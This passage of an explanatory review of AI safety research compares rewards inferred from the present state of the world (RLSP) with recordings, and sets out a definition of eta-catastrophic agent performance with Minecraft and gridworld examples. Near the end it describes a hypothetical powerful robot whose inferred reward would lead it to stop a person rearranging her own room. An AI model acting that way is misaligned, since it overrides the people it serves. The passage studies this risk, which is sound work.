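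Shah still expected the recordings to do much better, even if RLSP had a longer horizon, because they would provide so much data and because RLSP is sensitive to errors in its dynamics and features. He thought RLSP's reward might be safer to maximise because it tends to keep the world the same, even though it captures less of what people care about. But he thought that maximising either reward would turn out badly. Both agreed that the comparison mattered less than the observation that the state of the world contains a lot of information about what people want.

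The vase example gives another reason to doubt that a long horizon can replace recordings, since the inferred weight hardly changed once the horizon passed ten steps. Lengthening the horizon also means assuming more about the past instead of observing more of it, as a longer recording would. But people may accept a robot that looks around their living room much more readily than one that films them for a year.

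### Measure how much an agent could undo

Penalties and inferred rewards both require a way to judge how bad an outcome is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, published by Marklund and colleagues in November 2026, provides one that starts, as RLSP does, from a world that people have already improved. Most theory compares an agent's performance with the best possible result, which cannot distinguish a slightly disappointing agent from a disastrous one. Comparing it with the worst possible result is no better, because a malicious agent would achieve that result, and the usual worry is about an indifferent one.

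The definition uses the baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ (no agent) and the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ (a course of events unrelated to people's wishes). An agent's performance $V$ is η-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

where η (eta) runs from 0 to 1. At η = 0.5, the agent has undone at least half of the difference between the two values. All the values are averages over the designer's uncertainty, so the definition judges a way of building agents before anyone knows how a particular one will turn out.

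Marklund and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a full drop to the orthogonal value deserves to be called a catastrophe. It is set in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A person spends a long time building their dream city and can then bring in an AI agent to help finish it. The world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. Nobody trained an agent for this experiment.

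The paper defines the orthogonal course of events as a random one that is independent of what the person wants and whose probabilities are described by the shortest possible computer program. One short program fills every cell at random at every step, and another leaves the whole world empty. Both destroy the city. A program that reliably produced parks and fine buildings would have to describe them, and Marklund and colleagues think that would take more than the 12 symbols they count for the program that fills cells at random. For the same reason, a short program would hardly ever produce a city the person detests, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The value of the orthogonal course of events is therefore terrible, but well above the worst case.

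This argument is informal. The paper proves the more general claim that if only a tiny fraction of programs of any length produce good outcomes, a distribution with a short description cannot give those outcomes much probability. The proof doesn't rule out a contrived programming language in which the ideal city happens to have the shortest description. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same team, addresses the same problem by giving a lower bound on how much a reward must convey about people's preferences to pick out a safe outcome.

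The definition also covers things that RLSP misses. Marklund and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues for the point that past human activity makes the present state informative about preferences, but Marklund and colleagues' baseline includes everything that suits people, whether or not anyone worked for it. An agent that removed the oxygen from the air would fall far below the baseline, although RLSP would never infer that people want oxygen. However, computing the baseline value requires people's true reward, so the definition is a tool for theorists and doesn't specify how a robot should act.

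Marklund and colleagues calculate the values exactly for a small gridworld with one best square and one worst square. The world starts fairly near the best square because of past human effort, and people keep moving it closer. The orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they are expected to make.

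Those figures show how status quo bias could do harm in a more powerful agent. People get the full 7.8 if the robot stands in a corner and lets them continue, but only 4.1 if it keeps the world exactly as it found it. That makes the second robot's performance about 0.47-catastrophic, even though it has broken nothing. The inferred reward favors the observed state regardless of who might change it, so a robot powerful enough to stop Alice from rearranging her own room would have a reason to do so.
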